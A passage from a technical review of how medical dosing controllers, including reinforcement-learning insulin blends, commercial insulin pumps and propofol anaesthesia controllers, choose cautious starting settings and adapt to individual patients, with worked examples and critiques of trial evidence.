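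If the safe controller proposes 2 units and the learned one proposes 5, a weight of 0.9 on the safe controller gives a dose of 2.3 units, and a weight of 0.5 gives 3.5. For a patient who can tolerate at most 3 units, the weight must stay at or above two thirds, but the method does not enforce this. The weight falls when the learned controller appears to do better, even though this does not establish that its doses are safe. The weight can rise again if the estimated reward drops, but the program cannot separately detect that the patient has changed.

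The paper's first theorem bounds how far the expected reward of the blend can differ from that of the safe controller. The bound is proportional to $1-\beta(s)$ and to the difference between the two proposed actions, so early in training the blend performs almost like the safe controller. Because the bound applies to average reward, it does not rule out a rare fatal overdose. It is also likely to be loose, because its constant includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, where $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count.

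In simulation, the blend had no failures in the first 100 glucose-control episodes of any of the five runs. The same learning algorithm without the safe controller failed in an average of 19, and in 59 on a harder task with both insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The safe controller alone had no failures either, but it could not improve. These results are a good argument for starting with a model-based controller.

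Tian and colleagues then made the simulated patient differ from the model. Failures appeared only when two of the patient's parameters were both at or below three eighths of their values in the model. In every failure, the safe controller went wrong because it relied on the inaccurate model. The learned controller eventually corrected for this, but only after episodes that would have injured a real patient. The first policy therefore still needs to be justified for unusual patients, even with blending.

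*Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler blend to adjust the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate at meals. The program adds a learned correction to a conservative supervisory one and sets the learned correction's weight to zero while glucose is in range, so it does not experiment on a patient who is doing well. The supervisory correction does not apply to changes in the background insulin rate, where an error would last all day.

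### Slowing relaxation with a strong prior

A controller can also relax slowly by treating its cautious starting assumptions as data. *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a program that decides how intensively to monitor patients at home and does not set doses. A patient's health is a number from 0 (critical) up to a maximum. The policy is a threshold, and patients at or below it get intensive monitoring. A high threshold is cautious but costly, so relaxing the policy means lowering the threshold.

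The program does not know how often patients improve under each kind of monitoring. It estimates this by

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n_0\,\lambda_{\text{prior}}+\text{number of improvements}}{n_0+\text{number of observations}}$$

where the *prior strength* $n_0$ is the number of observations that the starting assumption counts for. Suppose the prior says that patients under intensive monitoring improve 60 percent of the time, and the first 50 observations include 27 improvements, or 54 percent. With $n_0=10$, the estimate drops to 55 percent. With $n_0=1{,}000$, it stays at 59.7 percent and the policy hardly moves.

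The safety theorem says that the threshold in use never falls below the optimal one, at any time during learning, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$n_0\;\geq\;\frac{\sigma^2\ln(4/\delta)}{2\,\varepsilon\,(\Delta+\varepsilon)}$$

$\sigma^2$ measures the noise, $\varepsilon$ is an error in the estimates that is too small to change the optimal threshold, and $\Delta$ is how far the prior errs on the cautious side. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.05$, a failure probability of 5 percent requires $n_0$ of about 910, and 0.1 percent requires about 1,730. The proof covers the whole learning period at once, so errors do not accumulate as they do when a plausible set is updated with a fixed 95 percent margin.

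In simulations with an optimal threshold of 12 and a starting threshold of 16, the policy dropped below the optimum at some point in 82 of 100 runs with $n_0=10$, in 50 with $n_0=100$, and in none with $n_0=1{,}000$. Most of the drops were small, and at $n_0=100$ only one run went more than one step below the optimum. The simulations do not quite meet the theorem's assumptions, because the prior for the burden of ordinary monitoring equals the true value instead of erring on the cautious side.

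The theorem depends entirely on the prior erring toward caution. If the prior is too optimistic, a large $n_0$ keeps the policy unsafe for longer. The theorem also guarantees only that the policy is at least as cautious as the optimal one, and does not limit how many patients become critical. *Predictive Performance of Bayesian Methods to Forecast Vancomycin Concentration* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite adjustment, a flattened prior that gives more weight to the patient's own blood levels, in 110 critically ill children.

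Poor outcomes can raise the threshold again, but slowly, because old observations never lose their weight. Suppose the estimated improvement rate is 20 percent after 10,000 observations, including the prior, and the true rate then falls to 10 percent. Another 1,000 observations would lower the estimate only to 19 percent. The program also pools data from all its patients and gives them the same threshold, so its estimate describes the monitoring service rather than any one patient's hidden condition. A dosing controller has to learn from one patient at a time. At three mealtime doses a day, that patient's data would take ten months to count as much as a prior with a strength of 910.

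## How insulin pumps start and adapt

Marketed insulin pumps adapt within days because they estimate very little about the patient. They mainly estimate total daily insulin, the number of units a person uses in 24 hours for meals and background needs combined. Someone who uses 20 units a day usually responds more strongly to each unit than someone who uses 80, so this total is a rough estimate of the patient's state.

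Three systems sold in the United States get their first estimate in different ways. The Omnipod 5, made by Insulet, starts from background rates that the user and a clinician choose. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G records at least two days of ordinary pump use before automatic dosing begins. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, needs only the user's body weight. The last column of the table gives the minimum daily insulin with which each system can work, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* (Chillakanti, Young and colleagues, 2024).

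| System | Source of the first estimate | Automatic dosing begins | Estimate changes | Minimum daily insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | Chosen background rates | At once, but restrained | At each Pod change | 5 units |
| MiniMed 780G | Insulin already delivered | After at least 48 hours | Every 24 hours | 8 units |
| iLet | Body weight | At once | Continually | 8 units |

### The Omnipod's restrained first Pod

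Insulet's Omnipod 5 uses a small disposable pump, called a Pod, that sticks to the skin and lasts up to three days. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system starts. The user enters a 24-hour profile of background insulin rates and can turn on automatic dosing as soon as the glucose sensor connects. Every five minutes, the algorithm compares current and predicted glucose with a target and gives a small dose. Insulet restrains the algorithm on the first Pod until the user activates the second.

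The trial's main report does not specify how tight this restraint is. As described there, the restraint ends at a Pod change rather than when the estimate becomes certain enough. Users can add caution by choosing a higher glucose target, between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Forlenza and colleagues suggest starting with a high target for people who do not feel the warning signs of low glucose.

At each later Pod change, the system calculates a new baseline, the adaptive basal rate. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* (Marks, Chu and colleagues, 2025) gives this rate as half the average total daily insulin over the last four or five Pods. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Adolfsson, Hanas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average gives recent Pods more weight and that the pump can deliver up to four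 times the adaptive rate to bring down high glucose. Adaptation generally settles after two or three Pod changes, or six to nine days, and the user's original rates then no longer affect automatic dosing.

A person who uses 48 units of insulin a day, half of them at meals, has an adaptive rate of 1 unit an hour and a cap of 4 units an hour. One hour at the cap delivers 3 units more than the adaptive rate, which would lower glucose by 120 mg/dL if the person's sensitivity is 40 mg/dL per unit. The cap is therefore too high to prevent an overdose by itself, and safety depends on the algorithm cutting delivery in time.

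The cap also changes with the estimate. If an infection kept this person at 4 units an hour for three days, and mealtime doses stayed the same, total daily insulin would reach 120 units. If the new estimate used only that Pod, the adaptive rate would rise to 2.5 units an hour and the cap to 10. Averaging over earlier Pods makes the increase smaller but also slows the return to normal after the infection, when the baseline may be too high for several days.

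If the sensor signal drops out, the Omnipod 5 delivers insulin at the adaptive rate or the rate in the user's profile, whichever is lower. This is sensible after an infection, because the profile rate has not risen with the adaptive rate. It protects less well against too much insulin on the first Pod, when both rates come from the profile, and it does not protect against too little insulin.

### Two days of data for MiniMed

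Medtronic is more cautious about the first estimate. Marks and colleagues write that the 780G needs 48 hours of insulin delivery history before the user can turn on SmartGuard, its automatic mode. Until then, the pump runs in manual mode on preset rates. In *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, Nwokolo and Hovorka (2023) review the MiniMed family, including the older 670G, and say that set-up uses the total daily dose and estimates of fasting glucose and blood insulin concentration.

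The two days show how much insulin the patient received, which may differ from how much the patient needed. If the preset rates are too high and the patient keeps eating to prevent low glucose, the pump records a high total and begins automatic dosing with an overestimate of the patient's needs. Waiting longer would not correct this, because the extra days would contain the same error.

The 780G then recalculates the daily insulin total and the patient's insulin sensitivity every 24 hours, and uses a single sensitivity for the whole day. When background delivery has reached its maximum and glucose is above 120 mg/dL, the pump can also give automatic correction doses every five minutes. Adolfsson and colleagues report that these doses are limited to 8 percent of the daily total in 45 minutes.

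For the person who uses 48 units a day, that limit is 3.8 units, enough to lower glucose by about 154 mg/dL. From a starting level of 130 mg/dL, the full amount could be fatal. The pump therefore also predicts whether a correction would take glucose below about 79 mg/dL in the next two hours. This prediction depends on the estimated sensitivity, so an error in the daily total can both raise the limit and make the pump underestimate how far glucose will fall.

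### Body weight as a starting estimate

The iLet starts from an assumed daily insulin need of 0.6 units per kilogram of body weight, or 42 units for a person who weighs 70 kg. The user enters no background rates and does not count carbohydrates. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of the commercial systems, describes three connected algorithms for background insulin, corrections and meals.

On their usual treatment, the 18 adults in the Omnipod trial averaged 0.56 units per kilogram (range 0.19 to 0.83), and the 18 children averaged 0.90 (range 0.46 to 1.36). The iLet's assumption of 0.6 would be about three times what the lowest-dose adult usually took, and less than half what the highest-dose child took. If adults' needs follow a bell curve with the trial's average and spread, roughly 60 percent of them need less than 0.6.

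The assumption is therefore cautious for most children but close to average for adults. A fixed dose that was safe for every adult would have to be far lower. Beta Bionics can start near the average only because the pump reduces or stops insulin when glucose falls, and because the assumed total is a starting point for the algorithms rather than a fixed dose.

At meals, the user announces the type of meal and whether it is the usual size, larger or smaller. The pump learns a dose for each kind of announcement. It gives about 75 percent of the estimated need at once (Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues, 2024, *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*). This leaves some room for error if the estimate is too high. Users cannot give themselves extra insulin through the pump to correct high glucose, and clinicians cannot change the algorithms' doses.

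Clinicians can choose a glucose target, which Chillakanti and colleagues list as 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, and they can alter the starting dose by entering a different weight. Marks and colleagues suggest changing the weight for people who use U200, a double-strength insulin, in pumps designed for ordinary insulin. (The FDA has not approved this use.) A person who needs 120 units of ordinary insulin needs only half the volume of U200, which the pump counts as 60 units. Entering a weight of 60/0.6 = 100 kg gives the right starting total, whatever the person actually weighs, so the clinician is using the weight field to set the initial dose by hand.

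Without a sensor, the iLet can work from finger-prick readings that the user enters. The pump treats them as sensor readings and may give or suspend insulin in response. The device summary hosted by the consultancy Innolitics advises using this mode for as short a time as possible. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, a European review, adds that the pump sets its own background rate even when automatic control is off. If that rate is too high, the fallback rate is too high as well. The Omnipod 5 at least has an independent rate for comparison once it has adapted.

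### Changes that the insulin history misses

A patient's sensitivity to insulin can change within minutes, too quickly to be captured by a daily total that describes the past few days. Moser and colleagues, writing for the European Association for the Study of Diabetes and the International Society for Pediatric and Adolescent Diabetes, describe how this can cause problems around exercise. A runner eats a snack before setting off to keep glucose from falling too low. Glucose rises, and the pump responds with more insulin just before the run increases the insulin's effect. Some systems also keep giving automatic corrections during exercise.

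The main way to prepare these pumps for exercise is for the user to set a higher glucose target one to two hours beforehand and reduce the dose for a recent meal by 25 to 33 percent. On the Omnipod 5, the exercise setting raises the target to 150 mg/dL and also restricts insulin delivery. Chillakanti and colleagues list a similar temporary target for the 780G but none for the iLet. For unplanned exercise, the user usually has to eat carbohydrate.

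The same weakness appears more abruptly when a patient switches to double-strength insulin (U200). If the patient keeps the old settings, each nominal unit has twice the effect. The Omnipod 5 would keep calculating its baseline from earlier Pods filled with ordinary insulin, so Marks and colleagues tell users to erase the history first. The 780G allows only one such reset in the pump's lifetime, and users must then repeat the 48 hours in manual mode.

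Slow changes are much easier for the pump to follow. Chillakanti and colleagues describe a pregnant Omnipod 5 user whose total daily insulin rose from 46.8 to 72.2 units by the end of the first trimester and reached 122.2 by delivery. Spread over about 13 weeks, the first increase is about 1.4 percent per three-day Pod, which an average over several Pods can easily follow. Her glucose was in the stricter range for pregnancy 68 percent of the time on average. This was one patient using the pump outside its approved purpose, so the case shows only that the method can follow a large but gradual change.

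### Results over weeks and months

There is strong evidence that these systems improve glucose control. The main iLet trial randomly assigned people (275 adults and 165 children, according to Adolfsson and colleagues) to the pump or their usual treatment for 13 weeks. Usual treatment could include another automated system, so the comparison was not only with manual dosing.

Kumar, Aakash and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, tabulate the published results by group. In one comparison of 107 adults on the iLet with 54 on usual treatment, the iLet group spent 11 percentage points more time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, or 2.6 hours a day. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months, improved by 0.5 points. Among children and adolescents, with 112 on the iLet and 53 on usual treatment, the gain in time in that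 glucose range was 10 points, or 2.4 hours a day.

Adults on the iLet had seven severe low-glucose events, and the control group, which was half the size, had two. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this unfavourable to the iLet would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time. The trial therefore does not show an added risk, but a substantial one remains possible. Kumar and colleagues pool four reports and find much higher odds of adverse events with the iLet, but two of the reports seem to describe the same 161 adults, so the pooled figure is unreliable.

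After the trial, 90 people from the control group switched to the iLet for 13 weeks. Their glucose control improved without an increase in low glucose, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch-language conference report. The switch is useful evidence because it repeats the trial's result in people who had already been observed for 13 weeks, though this phase had no control group.

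Nwokolo and Hovorka cite a six-month randomised trial of the MiniMed 670G by McAuley and colleagues, in which adults using it spent 15 percentage points more of their time in range than those on a conventional pump or injections. In a trial of the MiniMed 780G by Choudhary and colleagues, HbA1c fell by 1.42 points more than with injections and a glucose sensor. The difference was so large partly because the comparison treatment had no automation. *Closed-loop therapy* also reports records from more than 100,000 users of the 780G, who averaged 72 percent of the time in range and 2 percent below it.

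### The first days

We can learn little about the starting policy from these results, because averages over months hide what happens at the start. Suppose people spend 8 percent of their first three days below 70 mg/dL and 2 percent of the remaining time. The average over 13 weeks is then 2.2 percent, which looks acceptable. McAuley and colleagues took their main measurement from the last three weeks of a six-month study, so it excluded the start.

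Forlenza and colleagues' Omnipod trial is more informative, partly by accident. All 36 participants spent 14 days on their usual treatment, then 14 days on the Omnipod 5. Everyone had a glucose target of 130 mg/dL for the first 72 hours on the new pump, so the results for that target come mostly from the first Pod, when the algorithm was restrained. Participants could choose that target again in the last five days, but this made up only about a tenth of the adults' hours at 130 and just over a quarter of the children's.

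At this target, children were in range 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent on their usual treatment. Adults were in range 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.6 percent, and spent less time below 70. Glucose varied more than with later Pods, and Forlenza and colleagues think the restraint may have been the reason. A designer would want something close to this from a starting setting, a cautious policy that allows somewhat larger swings but still improves on the previous treatment.

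However, the participants were easier to start than many future users would be. All had used a pump before, the children for almost three years on average and the adults for more than ten, so most had background rates refined over a long time. The trial also excluded anyone with severe low glucose or ketoacidosis in the previous six months.

Staff also watched the participants closely. The first 16 spent two days under supervision in a hotel or rental house before going home, and the other 20 started at home only after that. Throughout the automated phase, investigators received a text message if a participant's glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 20 minutes, fell below 55, or stayed above 300 for an hour, and they then contacted the participant. Nobody had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis in the 14 days, but that result reflects both the pump and the staff's monitoring, which customers who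 start the pump at home don't get.

### Children with newly diagnosed diabetes

New patients are a harder test because they have no history of good settings and their insulin needs fluctuate. In the months after diagnosis, many enter a "honeymoon" phase, in which their surviving insulin-producing cells work again for a while. A dose that suited a child may then be too much a week later.

In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, DeSalvo, Linde and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 74 young people at one Texas hospital who started the Omnipod 5 within 90 days of diagnosis, after 47 days on average. None had ketoacidosis or severe low glucose in the first three months on the pump. Their glucose was in range 74 percent of the time in the first month, 72 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third, a decline that could be due to chance. The median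 user's glucose was between 54 and 69 mg/dL about 1 percent of the time.

| Age | Number | Average target of 130 mg/dL or higher | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | Time above 250 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | 16 | 75% | 58% | 17% |
| 6 to 11 | 37 | 11% | 74% | 7% |
| 12 to 17 | 21 | 5% | 80% | 4% |

Results in the youngest children illustrate the drawback of a cautious glucose target. Most of these children used a higher target, and the age group spent far more time at high glucose than the older groups, while low glucose was rare at every age. DeSalvo and colleagues think the target was a major reason for the high glucose. But young children also eat unpredictably and need very small doses, so a lower target might not have helped them as much as the table suggests.

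The study is weaker evidence that the pump can follow rapid changes. Median daily insulin rose by only 7 to 17 percent between the first and third months, depending on the age group. Individual children's doses may have changed much more, in either direction, but this would not be visible in the published medians. The study had no comparison group, and DeSalvo and colleagues excluded children who used their sensor too little or never turned on automatic dosing, so families who gave up on automation early may be missing.

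Even the first month's results come mostly from a pump that has already adapted, because adaptation takes six to nine days.

The other systems might start less smoothly in these patients. The median child under 6 used 7.4 units a day, below the 8-unit minimum for the 780G and the iLet. For a nine-year-old weighing 30 kg, the iLet would start from an assumed need of 18 units a day, while the median for children aged 6 to 11 in this study was 11.4. That child would depend on the pump correcting the error quickly. A pump that started from the child's injected doses would have less to correct.

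### Reinforcement learning in type 2 diabetes

None of these pumps relies on a reinforcement-learning program. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested such a program, RL-DITR, on hospital patients in Shanghai. It recommended doses for insulin injections, and a physician decided whether to give them.

Wang and colleagues trained the program before it treated anyone in the trial. They first used the records of 12,981 patients, covering 119,941 days of treatment, to build a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond. They then trained the dosing policy on this model, with a reward that rose as predicted glucose came closer to normal and a separate penalty that kept doses near those clinicians had given in the records.

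The penalty matters because the reward gives every reading below 70 mg/dL the same minimum score of −1, so a dose that leaves a patient at 65 scores no better than one that leaves the patient at 40. The glucose model's predictions were also off by an average of 2.28 mmol/L (about 41 mg/dL) in patients from another hospital, so true glucose could be close to 70 when the model predicted 110. Imitating clinicians probably contributed more to safety than the forecasts did.

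Before the trial, three specialists reviewed doses for 40 past patients and supplied their own as a reference. The program's doses differed from the reference by 1.18 units on average. Junior physicians' doses differed by 1.46 units, those of physicians with four to seven years of experience by 1.27, and senior physicians' by 0.95. The comparison measures agreement with experts, not how the doses would have affected the patients.

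The trial had 16 patients and no control group. Each began on the insulin regimen that their physician had chosen, and the program then adjusted the doses for up to five days. The physician in charge reviewed its recommendations twice a day and accepted 90.2 percent of them. Average finger-prick glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) in the last. Time in range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent, and time below range stayed just above 1 percent. No patient had severe low glucose.

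Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because the patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, received standard meals, and had no exercise scheduled. None of the 16 patients had severe low glucose, but with so few patients the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is 17 percent. The physicians also rejected about one recommendation in ten, and the effects those doses would have had are unknown. Wang and colleagues rightly call the trial a proof of concept.

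As far as the published methods show, the policy did not learn during treatment. The program recommended different doses only because new readings changed its estimate of the patient. The trial is therefore evidence that a policy trained on records can give reasonable advice under supervision. It did not test safe exploration, because the program never tried a dose to learn from it.

### How close the pumps come to the formal requirement

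Baumann and Schön require a starting setting that is safe, with a stated probability, in every hidden condition. The Omnipod 5 and the 780G avoid the hardest part of this requirement by using a different setting for each patient. A patient's earlier insulin doses contain years of information about insulin sensitivity, so much of the condition is no longer hidden when automation begins. This approach is closer to the drone controller of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which observes the conditions before it picks a setting. The iLet is closer to using one setting for everyone, since people of the same weight start with the same setting whatever their sensitivity.

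All three cases lack the stated probability. The FDA (2023) cleared the iLet's dosing software because it was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. That comparison does not establish a failure rate for each kind of patient. Innolitics notes that the public summary has no explicit list of acceptance criteria. Beta Bionics may have stronger evidence in its confidential files, but outsiders cannot check it.

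Published trials cannot fill the gap because they include too few patients of any one type. DeSalvo and colleagues saw no severe events among 74 patients, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the risk of one at about 4 percent over three months. For the 16 children under 6, the bound is 17 percent. The FDA cleared the iLet only for people aged six and over, which removes the youngest patients from the guarantee, but an adult who is unusually sensitive to insulin still meets every entry rule.

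The randomised trials show that automation leaves patients better off on average, which is a good reason to sell the pumps. That average benefit is a weaker reason not to examine how the pumps start, because the patients harmed by a starting policy may not be the ones who benefit later.

Manufacturers could examine low glucose in new users without another trial. The Omnipod 5 already uploads its glucose and insulin data automatically. Insulet could publish the time that new users spend below 54 and 70 mg/dL in their first 72 hours, grouped by age and by how much insulin per kilogram they turn out to need. With 100,000 users, a group that makes up 1 percent of them would contain 1,000 people. If a failure never occurred in that group, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.3 percent.

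## How anaesthesia controllers start and adapt

A propofol controller can learn a lot about its patient in the first ten minutes, whereas an insulin pump takes days to learn how much insulin a person needs. The propofol controller can learn this quickly because every general anaesthetic starts with a large change in dose. During *induction*, the patient goes from awake to unconscious, and the drug passes through most of the concentrations that the controller will use later. The surgeon operates during *maintenance*, when the controller has to hold the depth of anaesthesia steady. An anaesthetist watches throughout and can take over within seconds.

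The margin between too little propofol and too much can be very small. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) cites measurements in 12 patients aged 70 to 85. Propofol reached half its maximum effect on blood pressure at about 2 micrograms per millilitre, but reached half its maximum effect on depth of anaesthesia only above 7. Enough propofol to keep such a patient unconscious would therefore lower their blood pressure a lot. Anaesthetists usually add an opioid painkiller such as remifentanil, which greatly reduces the propofol concentration the patient needs.

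### Feedback that arrives late

Most of these controllers use the BIS for feedback, but its algorithm is proprietary and its delay varies. *Individualized closed-loop control of propofol anesthesia* (Soltesz, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) instead simulates the NeuroSense monitor, whose index has the same scale and agrees well with the BIS. This monitor smooths the signal with a known filter, equivalent to two successive 8-second lags. When brain activity changes suddenly, the index shows half of the change after about 13 seconds and 90 percent after about 31. The controller can reverse the filter mathematically to remove most of this delay.

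The patient's own response adds a longer delay. *Online and personalised control of the Depth of hypnosis during induction* (Mihai, Birs and colleagues, 2025) fitted models to the records of 20 patients and found that the BIS took 25 to 160 seconds to respond to propofol, with an average of 62. At the pump limit that Soltesz and colleagues set, the patient gets 3.33 mg a second, or about 206 mg in 62 seconds. The usual induction dose for a healthy 70 kg adult is 140 to 175 mg. A controller that ran the pump at full speed until the BIS responded could therefore overdose an average patient.

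### One robust controller

Many propofol controllers are PID controllers, which calculate the infusion rate $u$ from three terms. If $e$ is the gap between the reading and its target, then

$$u = K_P\,e + K_I\int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. The three gains are the controller's settings. Larger gains bring the patient to the target faster but can make the infusion overshoot and oscillate in a patient who responds more strongly than expected.

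A *robust* design limits this risk. Soltesz and colleagues pick the gains that best correct a disturbance, subject to

$$\max_{\omega}\left|\frac{1}{1+P(i\omega)\,C(i\omega)}\right|\leq M_s$$

where $P$ is the patient model, $C$ is the controller and $\omega$ is the frequency of the disturbance. The expression is the factor by which feedback amplifies or shrinks a disturbance at that frequency. A smaller $M_s$ leaves more room for the real patient to differ from the model. With $M_s=1.5$, for example, the patient could respond nearly three times as strongly as the model predicts before control became unstable. This resembles worst-case design, but it guards against a general error in the model and not against a list of hidden conditions.

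The Hill curve causes a further problem during induction. With a steepness of 2, a patient whose reading has dropped from 100 to 90 is only a fifth of the way to a target of 50, but already has a third of the concentration needed at the effect site. A controller that used the reading alone would respond as if the drug were hardly working, and its accumulated term would grow too large. Soltesz and colleagues therefore convert each reading into an estimated concentration, using the average steepness in the population, and control that instead.

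They also move the target gradually from awake to unconscious. In simulations of 44 patients, with models fitted to clinical data, induction took 7.1 minutes on average and overshot the target by only 1.6 percent. Mihai and colleagues aim for under four minutes. Propofol infusion is painful while the patient is awake, so a very cautious start can harm the patient before surgery begins. For this reason, *Individualized PID Control of Depth of Anesthesia Based on Patient Model Identification* (Soltesz, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) adds a short spike of propofol at the start.

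A single controller design does not always suit every patient. Mihai and colleagues report that their group's earlier population-based controller gave satisfactory results in only 8 of 22 simulated patients. These patients' long delays are probably part of the reason, because the average patient in the 2013 study had a delay of only about 15 seconds.

Some evidence from real patients also supports the robust approach. *Closed-Loop Anesthesia in Children using a PID Controller* (Soltesz, van Heusden and colleagues, 2012) concludes from a pilot study that one robustly tuned controller can deliver safe and adequate anaesthesia to children.

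### Retuning once, before surgery

Soltesz and colleagues (2013) use data from induction to fit the controller to the patient. The first controller is based on the patient's age and weight and an average sensitivity to the drug. While it runs, the program records the infusion and the index. It uses a standard pharmacokinetic model to calculate the blood concentration from the infusion, then fits four numbers: $EC_{50}$, the steepness of the Hill curve, the delay, and how quickly the effect follows the blood concentration. At the end of induction, the program recalculates the three gains and switches to them without a jump in the infusion rate. The gains stay fixed for the rest of the operation.

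The induction data cannot uniquely determine all four numbers, because a steeper curve with one delay can fit almost as well as a flatter curve with another. Soltesz and colleagues therefore estimate the steepness first and hold it fixed while they refine the rest. The resulting model may not describe the patient's physiology correctly, but it only has to be good enough for choosing the controller's gains.

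The program retunes only once because it cannot distinguish the effects of surgery from a change in the patient's response to the drug. A controller that kept adapting might treat the effect of an incision as resistance to the drug and increase its gains, then react too strongly when the surgeon paused. According to the 2011 paper, such drift can make control unstable.

In the 2013 study, the researchers created 20 variants of each of the 44 patient models, so that the standard pharmacokinetic model was wrong by a realistic amount. They then simulated an operation with each of three ways of choosing the gains.

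| Gains during maintenance | Average error (index points) | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based, as in induction | 1.57 | 3.44 |
| Retuned after induction | 1.17 | 2.76 |
| Calculated from the true patient model | 1.08 | 2.63 |

Retuning reduced the average error by 25 percent, about four fifths of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the patient would have brought. But the reduction was only 0.4 points, and the acceptable range is 20 points wide. The population-based controller was already so good that this gain might make no clinical difference. Retuning also slightly worsened the average bias, and it could not improve induction, which was over before retuning took place.

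Soltesz and colleagues call the study preliminary. They did not fully examine noise, lost signals or disturbances during induction, any of which could distort the fit. For example, if staff insert the breathing tube while the program is still collecting data, and this raises the index by 10 points, the controller gives more propofol to bring the index back to 50. With a steepness of 2, the program would overestimate $EC_{50}$ by about 22 percent and make the new gains too large by a similar amount. A robust design can tolerate such an error, but with a smaller safety margin.

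Some controllers do adapt continuously. In *An Adaptive Neuro-fuzzy Strategy in Closed-loop Control of Anesthesia* (2019), a second program judges the patient's response and keeps adjusting the controller's parameters. The paper reports that the controller reached the target in two to four minutes without overdose or underdose, but only in simulations of 12 patients. Even if none of the 12 had a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 22 percent.

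### Patients for whom personal tuning failed

Mihai and colleagues retune earlier, during induction. The patient first gets a short, fast infusion of propofol. Once the BIS has clearly fallen, the program finds when the fall began, which gives the delay, and fits a *fractional-order* model to the response. This kind of model uses derivatives of non-whole order, such as 1.05, so a few parameters can describe a drug that spreads unevenly through tissue. The program then calculates a controller for that patient. These calculations take at most 77 seconds.

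The researchers tested the method on the models of the 20 patients, and it succeeded on 17. The other three took too long to reach the target range, 315 to 386 seconds, because they had long delays. When the researchers added surgical disturbances for the 17, one patient with a delay of 145 seconds took slightly over 300 seconds to recover, which exceeded the limit.

Even the count of 17 successes may be too high. The paper's criterion is induction within four minutes, but two of the patients it counts as successes took 298 and 340 seconds. By that criterion, 15 of the 20 patients passed. None of the five slow patients had a BIS below 40 once induced, so the controller erred on the side of caution.

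Tuning a controller to an individual patient cannot remove the delay in that patient's response, so if the patient takes two and a half minutes to respond, the safe choice is to adjust the dose slowly. An anaesthetist could instead give a standard dose and wait, relying on experience with other patients.

This test was easier than the one in the 2013 study. Mihai and colleagues apparently tuned each controller on a patient model and tested it on the same model, as in the last row of the table above. The simulated inductions also seem to use the personal controller from the first dose, although in surgery the program would need part of induction to fit the model. The researchers acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee and suggest adding a check that alerts staff when the program fails to find a good controller.

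In *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*, Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues (2026) leave induction to the anaesthetist's usual protocol, which gives the controller an established starting policy. Their program gathers data during induction, tunes itself at the end, and then controls propofol, remifentanil and a muscle relaxant together. In virtual patients, the newest version controlled the depth of anaesthesia better than its predecessor, but controlled pain responses somewhat less well.

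### A layer that overrides the controller

Yousefi and colleagues leave the controller unchanged and add a *safety-preserving layer*, which reduces the infusion when the drug concentration or blood pressure is about to cross a limit. If the layer checked only the current values, it would act too late. Suppose blood pressure may fall by at most 50 percent and has already fallen by 45 percent. If the propofol already in the blood will lower it by another 10 percentage points, stopping the pump now cannot keep it within the limit.

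The layer therefore uses the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which at least one permitted infusion keeps every value within its limits for a given period. Well inside the kernel, the ordinary controller sets the dose. Near the edge, the layer can blend that dose with a safe one. The weights in this blend depend on how close the patient is to the edge, whereas Tian and colleagues use a similar blend with weights that depend on estimated reward.

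When the patient's response is unknown, the layer accepts only states in the kernels of all the candidate patient models. Yousefi and colleagues present a theorem that a single infusion policy is then safe for every model. This cannot be true of all systems, because two models may require opposite actions in the same state. It is plausible for propofol because the layer's limits guard only against too much drug, so giving less is safer in every model.

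The researchers simulated nine at-risk patients, using models fitted to clinical data. They first assumed that the layer had an exact model of each patient's response. When blood pressure could fall by at most 30 or 40 percent, some patients did not reach adequate anaesthesia. With a limit of 50 percent, all nine did. The stricter limits themselves therefore prevented adequate anaesthesia in some patients, and learning more about those patients would not have helped.

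A limit of 50 percent is very permissive because it would allow a mean arterial pressure of 90 mmHg to fall to 45, whereas anaesthetists usually try to keep it above about 65. In practice, they could raise the pressure with a drug that this system does not control.

The researchers then had the layer treat each patient's response as unknown. Blood pressure stayed within the 50 percent limit in every patient, but most never completed induction. The layer had to protect the most sensitive patient in the set, so it withheld propofol from everyone else too. It had no lower limit on anaesthesia, so it met all its constraints even though most patients were too lightly anaesthetised for surgery.

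### Ruling out patient models

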